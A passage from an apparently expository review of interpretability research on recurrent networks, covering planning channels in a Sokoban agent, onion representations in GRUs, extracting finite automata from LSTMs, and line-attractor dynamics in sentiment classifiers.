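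The same kernels also erase bad plans. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there. The kernels then spread the negative value along the path in both directions, as they would a positive one, and the path disappears. This leaves room for an alternative route. When two routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

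This account predicts that the network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. Nothing in the path channels measures a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 moves long and the other seven, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

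They also blocked the erasing mechanism by making negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers think that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as selecting between competing routes.

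### How much of the Sokoban network the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next. Before each move, they erased what the channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

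They also edited channel values at 10,000 points in games so that, if the labels were right, the player should make a different move from the one the network had chosen.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, copied to the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Future pushes of boxes | 20 | 86.3% |
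| Future steps of the player | 10 | 53.2% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | not given |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 | not given |
| Unknown | 21 | not given |

The figure for the player's-step channels is low because they only matter when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was. The erasing test measures how much the network relies on a channel's stored values, not how important the channel is in general. The eight channels for the next move control the player almost perfectly, yet they are among the 37 channels whose stored values hardly matter, because the network recomputes them at each move.

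Earlier researchers had located the same plans with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict future moves from the network's state. Edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for boxes but only 20.7% for the player's steps. The probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe's accuracy shows that the information is present in the state, but not which channels the network uses.

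Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network. They cannot explain when it switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They gave up on labeling 21 channels, which they consider not very useful. The forward and backward kernels show a clear pattern when averaged, but most individual kernels do not match it.

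The labels are also approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's values from the current positions and the moves that followed, the average correlation for box channels was 0.66, compared with 0.21 from current positions alone, so these channels do contain information about the future. But a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation, and the combined channels, at 0.48, were not far above the unlabeled ones, at 0.40. The true fit is probably better, since the calculation leaves out details such as plans that the network considered and dropped.

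Four other networks with different random starting weights developed similar structures. An automatic labeling method found 28 to 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. All four had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend paths in both directions, and most showed clear suppression between directions. This is good evidence that training tends to find the same general solution, but weaker evidence for the details, because the automatic labels match the manual ones only moderately well and the researchers did not repeat the erasing and editing tests on these networks.

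This success may not extend to LSTMs that read text. The Sokoban network has a map of the board built into its state, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square, but no such map exists for the meaning of a review. The network also carries most of its plan through the hidden state and makes little use of the features that distinguish an LSTM. Replacing its forget gates with their average values reduced performance by only 2.66%, and doing the same to the cell state carried over from the previous move reduced it by about 21%.

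### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Combinations of units may be readable even if single units are not. A weighted sum of units corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible states, and a single unit is the special case in which every other weight is zero. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as such directions. Plenty of evidence supports its weak form, that networks encode some concepts this way. The strong form is that they encode all concepts this way.

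If the strong form were true, researchers could read any concept just by finding the right direction or, for a concept with many possible values, the right small group of directions. They could then change the concept by changing the state along those directions, without affecting anything else. Many current methods search only for codes of this type.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in GRUs, which are simpler relatives of LSTMs. The GRUs had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned to do this, with 95% to 100% accuracy.

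The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own group of directions. To test this, they took the states after two different sequences, copied the supposed directions for some positions from the first state into the second, and checked whether the network then repeated the second sequence with the first sequence's symbols at those positions. This worked for large networks and failed completely for small ones. They then guessed that the directions stored pairs of neighboring symbols, which explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

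### Onion representations

The gates suggested how each network stored the sequence. In a network with 1,024 units, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept the symbols from its own part of the sequence. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each new symbol therefore entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to get at the next one.

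A single number is enough to show how this works. Let the symbol A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply each new symbol by 0.4 times the previous scale. The sequence ABBA becomes

$$1 - 0.4 - 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.504$$

The result is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.496, which is negative, so the second symbol is B. Adding 0.4 gives −0.096, so the third is also B, and adding 0.16 gives 0.064, so the last is A. This always works because, with a factor below 0.5, the later symbols combined are too small to change the sign. The GRUs can do the subtraction because they receive each symbol they output as their next input.

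The second symbol cannot be read from the state with a single threshold. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB give state values of 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4, so the second symbol alternates between A and B as the value falls. Someone who knows the scale can still change the second symbol easily. Adding 0.8 turns the value for AB into the value for AA, and the value for BB into the value for BA.

The researchers used the same idea to edit the trained networks. They learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position, and replaced a symbol by adding the scaled difference between two vectors. The table shows how often each kind of edit made the network repeat the intended sequence.

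| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion scales | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues checked whether the search for directions works on small networks by training networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel off the layers. With 64 units, these networks still solved the task, and edits to the directions for pairs worked 95% of the time. The method can therefore find directions in a network of that size if they exist, and lack of space alone does not force a network to use an onion code.

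### What a search for directions can miss

A linear probe recovered the full sequence from the 64-unit network's state only 1% of the time, and a probe with a non-linear layer only 4%. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time recovered it 97% of the time. Someone who searched the network only for directions would therefore wrongly conclude that its state was disordered, or even that it did not contain the sequence. A probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks some information or that the information has no simple description.

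The onion code is arguably simpler than a code with a separate direction for every symbol in every position. That code needs 9 × 30 = 270 directions, while the onion code needs 30 directions and a rule for shrinking them. The onion code is hard to find because researchers have to think of the rule before they can test it.

Successful edits also don't prove that a description is the only correct one. The onion edits also worked in 94% to 95% of cases in the two largest networks, even though those networks have separate directions for each position. This is probably because those networks also close their gates in order, so a set of scales can approximate their code fairly well. The problem gets worse as researchers allow more complicated translations between a network's state and their description of it, because with no limits researchers can make almost any description fit.

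It is unclear how common onion codes are outside this task. They suit a network that retrieves a list in order, but would be awkward for one that needs the fifth item without the first four. Csordás and colleagues did not test LSTMs, though they expect other gated networks to benefit from the same trick. They also note that large language models must fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small state, which may create the same pressure to compress. The result refutes the claim that recurrent networks use only directions, but for now it gives researchers little reason to stop looking for directions first.

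## Can an LSTM be rewritten as a finite set of rules?

A description of what an LSTM stores leaves out how each new symbol changes the stored information. A finite automaton describes such changes with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them on each input symbol. If a small automaton always gave the same outputs as a trained LSTM, people could read the LSTM's behavior off a short table. Researchers have extracted such automata from many networks trained on simple artificial languages, but have had much less success with networks trained on ordinary text.

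### A two-state automaton

The odd-or-even task from earlier needs only two states. The automaton starts in "even" and follows this table:

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 1 |

The table has four transitions and covers strings of any length.

Every LSTM running on a computer is technically a finite automaton, because computers store numbers with finite precision. But the small film-review LSTM described earlier carries 336 numbers from one word to the next. At 32 bits each, they have 2¹⁰⁷⁵² possible combinations, a number with 3,237 digits. The useful question is therefore whether a far smaller automaton behaves the same way.

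### Dividing the hidden states into regions

Early methods assumed that a network which has learned an automaton keeps its hidden states in separate clumps, one for each state of the automaton. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
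2. Divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of the automaton.
3. For each region and each symbol, note which region the network usually moves to.
4. Merge any states that make no difference to the output.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each unit into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, a network of eight units, the size they used, has 256 regions, and a network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this on networks that had learned ten-state automata. The extraction had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states but covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

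Clustering keeps the number of regions small, but the researcher usually has to choose that number in advance. If it is too low, one region covers hidden states that the network treats differently, and the procedure does not detect the mistake. Wang and colleagues tested clustering on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. One contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which a four-state automaton can recognize. In 130 attempts per type of network, clustering never recovered the correct automaton for this language from an LSTM or a GRU, although the networks made no errors on their training data. They suggest that the gates can respond differently to hidden states that are close together. If so, a method based on distance would miss the difference.

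Clustering has worked on some LSTMs. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, used it to extract automata from a small LSTM that had learned artificial grammars from psychology experiments. They also applied it to electrical diagrams. Nobody had written down the grammar of these diagrams, so there was no correct automaton to compare the result with, and they note that judging it takes further experiments or a human expert. An expert can judge whether an automaton is plausible for electrical diagrams, but not whether it describes the LSTM faithfully.

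### Extracting an automaton with queries

Weiss and colleagues let the network's behavior determine the number of states in the automaton. They used L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language, which the network answers by accepting or rejecting it. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it is wrong. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the proposed automaton with a second one, an abstraction of the network built by roughly dividing its hidden states into regions.

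Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. A simplified run goes like this:

1. L\* tests the empty string, "0" and "1". The network accepts the first two and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states.
2. After also testing "10" and "11", L\* proposes the two-state automaton in the table above, with "even" as the accepting state.
3. The abstraction starts with all hidden states in a single region. The method follows the automaton and the abstraction in parallel. On "1", the automaton moves to "odd" while the abstraction stays in its only region, so one region now corresponds to two different states.
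4. To find out which is wrong, the method looks for an ending that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Here, adding nothing is enough. The method runs the network on the two strings that led to the conflict, the empty string and "1".
5. The network accepts the empty string and rejects "1", as the automaton predicts. The abstraction is therefore too coarse, and the method splits the region so that the two hidden states are in different parts. Then the comparison starts again.

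If the network had disagreed with the automaton in step 5, the string would have been a counterexample, and L\* would have used it to revise the automaton. The process stops when the automaton and the abstraction agree, or when time runs out. Most refinements add only one region, but the first adds many, because otherwise the comparison could end while the automaton is still too simple.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the method checks it on the network. Every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings, so a large automaton means the network's behavior is complicated. But the automaton and the abstraction can agree while both differ from the network.

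### Small automata and unexpected errors

The method recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages from a GRU in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 LSTMs and GRUs on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. For 36 of these networks, extraction finished with exactly the intended language. For seven of the nine combinations of LSTM size and language type, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on an average of more than 99.7% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. Average agreement was about 93% for the other two combinations. In one of those, the method had accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language.

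Results differed for some networks trained on more realistic languages. The three networks in the table made no errors on at least 20,000 training strings or on 2,000 test strings, but the method quickly found strings that they wrongly accepted. No extraction finished within 400 seconds.

| Intended language | Network | A string it wrongly accepted | States in the last automaton | Agreement with the network on training strings |
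|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 25.net | 134 | close to chance |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | LSTM | aca11 | 118 | 100% |
| Lists without nesting in the data format JSON | GRU | [S, | 441 | 100% |

For the LSTM trained on digits, L\* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. It took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample "aca11", which showed that the automaton did not match the network. Someone who had stopped after a minute would have had a short, sensible description that agreed with every training and test string but was not faithful to the network. The 118-state automaton is closer to what the LSTM does but hard for a person to read.

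Using the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples was much more effective than random testing. On the email LSTM, random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

An extraction can also fail to finish because a finite automaton is the wrong kind of description. No finite automaton can recognize balanced parentheses, because it would have to count open parentheses without limit. When Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on this language, each proposed automaton handled parentheses up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample made L\* add one more level. The rule that every parenthesis must have a partner is short, but a finite automaton can only approximate it with more and more states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, suggest extracting automata with counters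 from LSTMs, since they can learn to count.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that an automaton extracted by dividing hidden states into regions may be an illusion. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Hidden states in the same region may not meet this condition, because states that are very close together can lead to different outputs later.

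Kolen showed that nearly identical starting states can lead to different outputs. He used a network of three units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit, and started it from a thousand states, all within 0.01 of a central point. After seven steps, some gave A and others B. After 50 steps, they had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits.

A simpler rule, which Kolen also uses, doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part. Suppose the output is A below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting from 0.3, the numbers are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Starting from 0.301, they are 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264 and 0.528. The outputs are the same for six steps and differ at the seventh. The outputs from 0.3 and 0.300001 first differ at step 19. Smaller regions therefore only delay the problem. In an automaton built on such regions,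 the next state seems random, although the underlying rule is deterministic.

Kolen's other argument concerns the person who draws the regions. Imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel, photographed at regular intervals. We write "r" if the dot is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left half. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the two lengths differ by at most one. A slower wheel gives longer runs. Wheels of many different speeds together therefore produce the sequences

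$$r^n l^n, \quad r^n l^{n+1}, \quad r^{n+1} l^n$$

for every $n$ above zero, where $r^n$ means $n$ r's in a row. No finite automaton can recognize this language, because it would have to remember a count of any size. The language is context-free, which is the next level of complexity and also includes balanced parentheses.

Suppose we instead divide the circle into three regions, "r", "c" and "l". Each turn then gives three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. No context-free grammar can match three counts, so this language is context-sensitive, a higher level still. Only the observer's regions have changed, not the wheels. Kolen and Pollack call this the observers' paradox. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a network seem equivalent to a finite automaton.

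Kolen makes an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then throw the network away. For them, it doesn't matter whether the automaton describes the network. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) follows this approach, clustering the hidden states of a recurrent network to build transducers, which are automata that turn one string into another.

### How far querying answers Kolen

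L\* assigns two strings to different states only after finding an ending that, when added to both, makes the network accept one and reject the other. This is the definition of a state that Kolen called for, except that L\* can test only finitely many endings. Weiss and colleagues still divide the hidden states into regions, but only to find strings worth testing.

This also removes most of the observers' paradox. For a network that accepts or rejects strings, the task already determines the input symbols and the two outputs, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them by deciding how to divide a circle. The paradox is weaker for a single trained network than for a collection of wheels. One wheel at one speed produces at most three different sequences per turn, and a finite automaton can easily recognize any series of those.

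The researcher still chooses what kind of description to look for, and that choice can hide behavior. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, examine a method that extracts grammars for nested brackets. The method treats every string with mismatched brackets as rejected, without running the network on it. They changed the method to test those strings too. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the original method produced an automaton with two states and the new one produced 53, because the transformer accepted some mismatched strings. Both methods gave the same grammar for balanced strings. The two-state automaton was correct for the strings it covered, but misleading about the transformer as a whole.

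Querying does not solve the problem of diverging states. If a network behaves like the doubling rule, L\* keeps finding new states until time runs out. This is still an improvement, because the researcher sees the automaton keep growing instead of getting a tidy but wrong one. But the method can still stop too early, as it did when it accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

A better reply to Kolen is that networks that learn an automaton well may not have diverging states. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that if a recurrent network robustly learns a language that a finite automaton can recognize, its hidden states must be organized like that automaton. A perfect test score doesn't guarantee robust learning, since the email LSTM had one and had not learned its language.

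Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, tracked how this organization develops. They trained a simple recurrent network with 100 units on the odd-or-even task, using every string of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network gave correct outputs for strings of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 merged pairs of hidden states produced the same future outputs, as Kolen's definition requires.

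They argue that hidden states merge because a small change in a hidden state causes only a small change in the output. If two nearby hidden states need the same outputs and one already gives the right ones, moving the other closer to it also corrects the other's outputs. Their theory predicts that states merge only with enough training data and small enough starting weights. In their experiments, networks without these kept the tree and did no better than guessing on strings of 100 symbols. The successful network still had more states than it needed, but merging the redundant ones gave exactly the two-state automaton.

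Merrill and Tsilivis found something similar in simple recurrent networks trained on the Tomita languages. They needed fewer strings to extract the correct automaton when they kept training a network that already had perfect accuracy. Both results come from small networks without gates, so they are only indirect evidence about LSTMs.

### Can anyone prove that a network and an automaton are equivalent?

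Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries because they expected answering them exactly to be intractable. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved this for several cases in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They compare a recurrent network that assigns a number to every string with a probabilistic automaton, which assigns probabilities to its moves.

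| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of ReLU units, unlimited precision | Do the two agree on every string? | undecidable |
| One layer of ReLU units, unlimited precision | Do they agree on every string up to a given length? | EXP-hard |
| Any computable activation function, with probabilities that sum to 1 | Do they differ by more than *c* on any string? | decidable |
| Any computable activation function, with probabilities that sum to 1 | Do they differ by more than *c* on any string up to a given length? | NP-hard |

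"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that agrees with a one-state automaton on every string exactly when a given program never halts. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. "EXP-hard" means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

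The third question is decidable because the probabilities sum to 1. We can check strings one by one until those checked account for at least $1 - c$ of the total probability in both models. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most $c$ in either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than $c$. This procedure always ends, but it may take an extremely long time.

Only the NP-hardness result extends to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether exact equivalence is undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which LSTMs use. An LSTM on a real computer has finitely many states, so an exact comparison is possible in principle, but it is infeasible for an LSTM with 2¹⁰⁷⁵² states. Like the earlier hardness results for explanations, these results concern the worst case and don't rule out a fast answer for a particular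 network.

Statistical guarantees are easier to get. Da Silva and Yovine test each proposed automaton on random inputs and accept it if it agrees with the network on all of them. At the $i$-th proposal, they use

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first proposal needs 369 inputs and the tenth needs 993. The chance of ever accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than 1% of such inputs is then at most 5%. This works for any model that accepts or rejects its input, including transformers. But the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way, and random testing is exactly what missed the errors of the email LSTM.

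### Rules for numbers and ordinary text

An automaton needs a finite alphabet, but many LSTMs take measurements such as river levels as input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, address this by labeling transitions with intervals of numbers. They trained simple recurrent networks on seven languages of numbers between −10 and 10, such as the sequences without three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata had at most four states and matched the networks on all the test sequences. But the user must divide the inputs into classes beforehand, much as Kolen's observer divides the circle. The right division was known for these languages because only the sign of each number mattered, but it would not be known for river levels.

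Text has a finite alphabet if we treat each word as a symbol, but with a vocabulary of 90,000 words, even a ten-state automaton has 900,000 transitions. L\* has to test each of them.

Murdoch and Szlam's phrase-searching classifier uses a simpler kind of rule. Each rule is a phrase of one to five words that, averaged over all its occurrences, contributes much more to one class than to the other. The classifier searches a text for these phrases, strongest first, and assigns the class of the first one it finds. The rules are easy to read. For example, "never go back there" makes a Yelp review negative, and "well worth your time" makes a film review positive.

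On the Treebank, the rules classified 76.2% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. They also scored seven points below the word-counting model that Murdoch and colleagues later trained. The rules came closer to the LSTM at answering questions about films from Wikipedia articles, with 74.3% correct compared with 80.1%, probably because these articles use standard wording, such as "written by" followed by a name.

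These figures measure how often the rules are right, which doesn't establish how often they agree with the LSTM. The rules and the LSTM could agree on anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2% of the Yelp reviews, given the accuracies reported earlier.

Murdoch and Szlam call their rules a first-order approximation and list film reviews that the LSTM classified correctly and the rules did not. The rules treat "happy ending" as positive, but one reviewer complains of "a last-minute happy ending" that is even less plausible than the rest of the film. They treat "mess" as negative, but another reviewer calls a film a gorgeous, "mind-blowing, breath-taking mess". Adding a rule for each exception would make the list longer, and nobody knows how many exceptions the LSTM has learned.

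## Can an LSTM be described by how its state moves?

An automaton jumps between separate states, but a network that classifies reviews may need something more like a running total of praise and complaint, which can take any value in a range. Such a total is easier to describe as a position that shifts as the network reads. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of change over time, has methods for finding where a state comes to rest and what moves it. Researchers who applied these methods to sentiment networks found that the state moved in a surprisingly simple way, and later extended their description to cover words such as "not".

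### Fixed points and slow points

A hidden state with 168 entries is a point in 168-dimensional space, and each word moves it. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when no informative input arrives. For example, a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has three fixed points. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there. From 0.1 it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and it settles at about 0.96. From −0.1 it settles at about −0.96. The unit can therefore store one yes-or-no value by settling at either the positive or the negative fixed point.

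The points at ±0.96 are stable because nearby states move towards them, while the point at 0 is unstable because nearby states move away. In a larger network, a fixed point can be stable in most directions and unstable in one or two. States from a wide area approach such a saddle point and then move away towards different stable points.

Simply running the network finds the stable points but almost never the saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, therefore search for states with the lowest speed. For a network that moves in steps, the quantity to minimize is

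$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, 0) - h \rVert^2$$

where $F(h, 0)$ is the next state when the input is zero. The search starts from a state that the network visited during its task and adjusts that state until $q$ stops falling. Researchers repeat it from hundreds or thousands of starting states. Where $q$ is zero, the state is a fixed point. Where $q$ is merely tiny, it is a slow point, and slow points matter too, because few realistic tasks require a network to remember anything forever.

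### Eigenvalues and time constants

A smooth curve looks straight from close up, and in the same way a network's update is nearly linear close to a fixed point $h^*$. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance of the state from $h^*$, then

$$\Delta h_t \approx J\,\Delta h_{t-1} + K x_t$$

The table $J$ holds the slopes of the update with respect to the old state, and $K$ holds its slopes with respect to the input. In the one-unit example, $J$ is a single number. It is 2 at the unstable point, so small distances from that point double at each step, and about 0.17 at the stable points, so small distances from them shrink to about 17% of their size at each step.

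With many units, $J$ usually mixes them. But there are special directions in which the linear update only stretches or shrinks a displacement, and the factor for such a direction is its eigenvalue. (Some eigenvalues come in pairs that also rotate the state.) An eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a memory that fades, and its time constant is the number of steps after which about 37% of a displacement is left:

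$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

For an eigenvalue of 0.99, $\ln 0.99$ is about −0.01005, so the time constant is about 100 steps. For 0.9 it is 9.5 steps, and for 0.5 it is less than two. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves a displacement indefinitely. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber achieved this by connecting a unit to itself with a weight of 1.

### Tests on simple tasks

Sussillo and Barak first tried the method on networks whose tasks they understood completely. One network with 1,000 units had to remember three bits and change each one only when a pulse arrived on that bit's input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with one unstable direction.

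To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually increased the size of one pulse. The state passed closer to a saddle each time, and once the pulse was large enough, the state switched to the new memory. Two other fixed points, each with four unstable directions, had "no obvious utility", so even here the map included features that didn't seem to help explain the network's behavior.

Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. It formed a nearly flat sheet of slow points, with a different pair of numbers at each position. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network's update with a series of linear ones, each taken from the nearest slow point, and these reproduced the state's movements fairly well. A third network produced waves of 51 different frequencies. The linear update around a fixed point predicted each frequency, although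 the state circled far from that point.

They chose these tasks to be simple, and said that it remained to be seen whether the method would help with harder ones.

### A line that counts praise and complaint

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to sentiment networks in 2019. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The two or three directions in which its state varies most account for about 90% of the variance over 1,000 test reviews, even though its activity looks very complicated when plotted unit by unit. In an untrained LSTM, the same reviews spread the state over many more directions, so the simplicity came from training.

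The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a slightly curved line. The output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the line, so moving the state along it changes the prediction. Researchers call such a line of stable resting points a line attractor. The state soon returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays near its new position if pushed along it.

The eigenvalues are consistent with this description. At each fixed point, most directions had short time constants, so information stored along them fades quickly. The slowest direction, which ran along the line, had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of a 175-word review, the average length in the dataset, the slowest direction retains about 84% of what the first word contributed, and the next two each retain about 17%.

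Positive words such as "amazing" push the state towards the positive end of the line, negative words such as "horrible" push it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it. Only the part of each push that feeds into the slowest direction lasts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that this part separates positive from negative words at every position along the line. They conclude that in nearly all cases the network is "simply counting the number of positive and negative words".

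They found much the same in LSTMs, GRUs, a third type of gated network and simple recurrent networks, on all three review datasets. One simple recurrent network, trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation instead. They analyzed the best-performing networks for each combination of network type and dataset, so the study gives less evidence about how much ordinary training runs differ.

This description is faithful to part of the LSTM, but it complicates the argument that LSTMs are black boxes. With a single slow direction and an eigenvalue near 1, the final position is the sum of one contribution per word. That is a linear model on word counts, which people contrast with LSTMs. The analysis made the LSTM easier to describe by finding that much of its computation was simple and linear.

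### Where the linear account fails

The linear approximation predicts a single step well but becomes inaccurate over a whole review. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it around the nearest fixed point to compute the next state, the typical error was about 10% of the size of the state. These errors built up over many steps, as small differences between forget gates do, and the linear trajectory diverged from the real one. The linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original.

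Linear models trained directly on reviews do nearly as well as the LSTM, so the linearized network scores poorly because of approximation errors rather than a general weakness of linear models. The line attractor therefore describes the main thing the LSTM does but cannot replace the LSTM.

The account also leaves out word order, so it cannot explain why shuffling the words lowers the accuracy of gated networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an unknown mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad".

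### How "not" changes the next words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for that mechanism in 2020, starting with an invented language for which they knew the right answer. Its words had values from −2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the values of the next four. GRUs trained to keep a running total again developed a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while modifiers pushed it off for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". While the state was off the line, words had a different effect.

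The two-unit network that reads "not bad" works in a similar way. The sum of its two stores acts as the position along the line, and the extra entry that equals 1 after "not" acts as the distance from the line. That distance changes the gates, which determine whether "bad" raises or lowers the sum.

To find modifiers in the Yelp GRU, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the table $K$, which describes the network's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" caused large changes. So did "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst", which few people would have listed as modifiers.

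After "not" or "extremely", the state left the line and returned within five to ten steps. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these departures, with words like "not" on one side and words like "extremely" on the other. The average time constant was 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. "Stars" responded mainly to the faster direction, which makes sense because the modifier comes immediately before the word in "zero stars" and "five stars".

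The change in the network's response can also be written compactly, since $K$ after a modifier was approximately its usual value plus a fixed table multiplied by the distance off the line. One such table captured 83% of the variation in $K$ across modifiers, two captured 96% and three 98%. Contextual decomposition had already suggested that LSTMs handle negation in a general way, and this account describes how a network can do it.

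The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed, at every step, the part of the GRU's state in the modifier directions. The GRU then treated "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" almost alike, but it still added up positive and negative words. Its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. They also analyzed an LSTM, and its modifiers and departures from the line looked very similar to the GRU's, but they report the removal experiment only for the GRU.

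These departures were not visible in the two directions with the most variance, where the line attractor lies. A description that covers 90% of the variance can therefore leave out nearly everything that distinguishes a network from a word counter. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how this can arise even in a linear network that only has to repeat a number after a delay. The best solution held the number in one lasting direction when they required small weights, but passed it through a chain of directions when they required little activity. In the second case, the directions with the most variance were no longer the ones that most influenced the output.

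### A word-counting model with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then put these effects into the word-counting model described earlier. In one version, a modifier simply rescales the usual weight of the words after it. If a single modifier $m$ occurred $s$ words ago, the next word contributes

$$\beta\,\bigl(1 + \alpha_m e^{-s/\tau_m}\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is the word's usual weight, $\alpha_m$ is the strength of the modifier and $\tau_m$ is its time constant. With invented values of −2 for the weight of "bad", −2 for the strength of "not" and 3 for its time constant, "bad" contributes +0.87 immediately after "not". With one word in between it contributes +0.05, and with two words in between −0.53.

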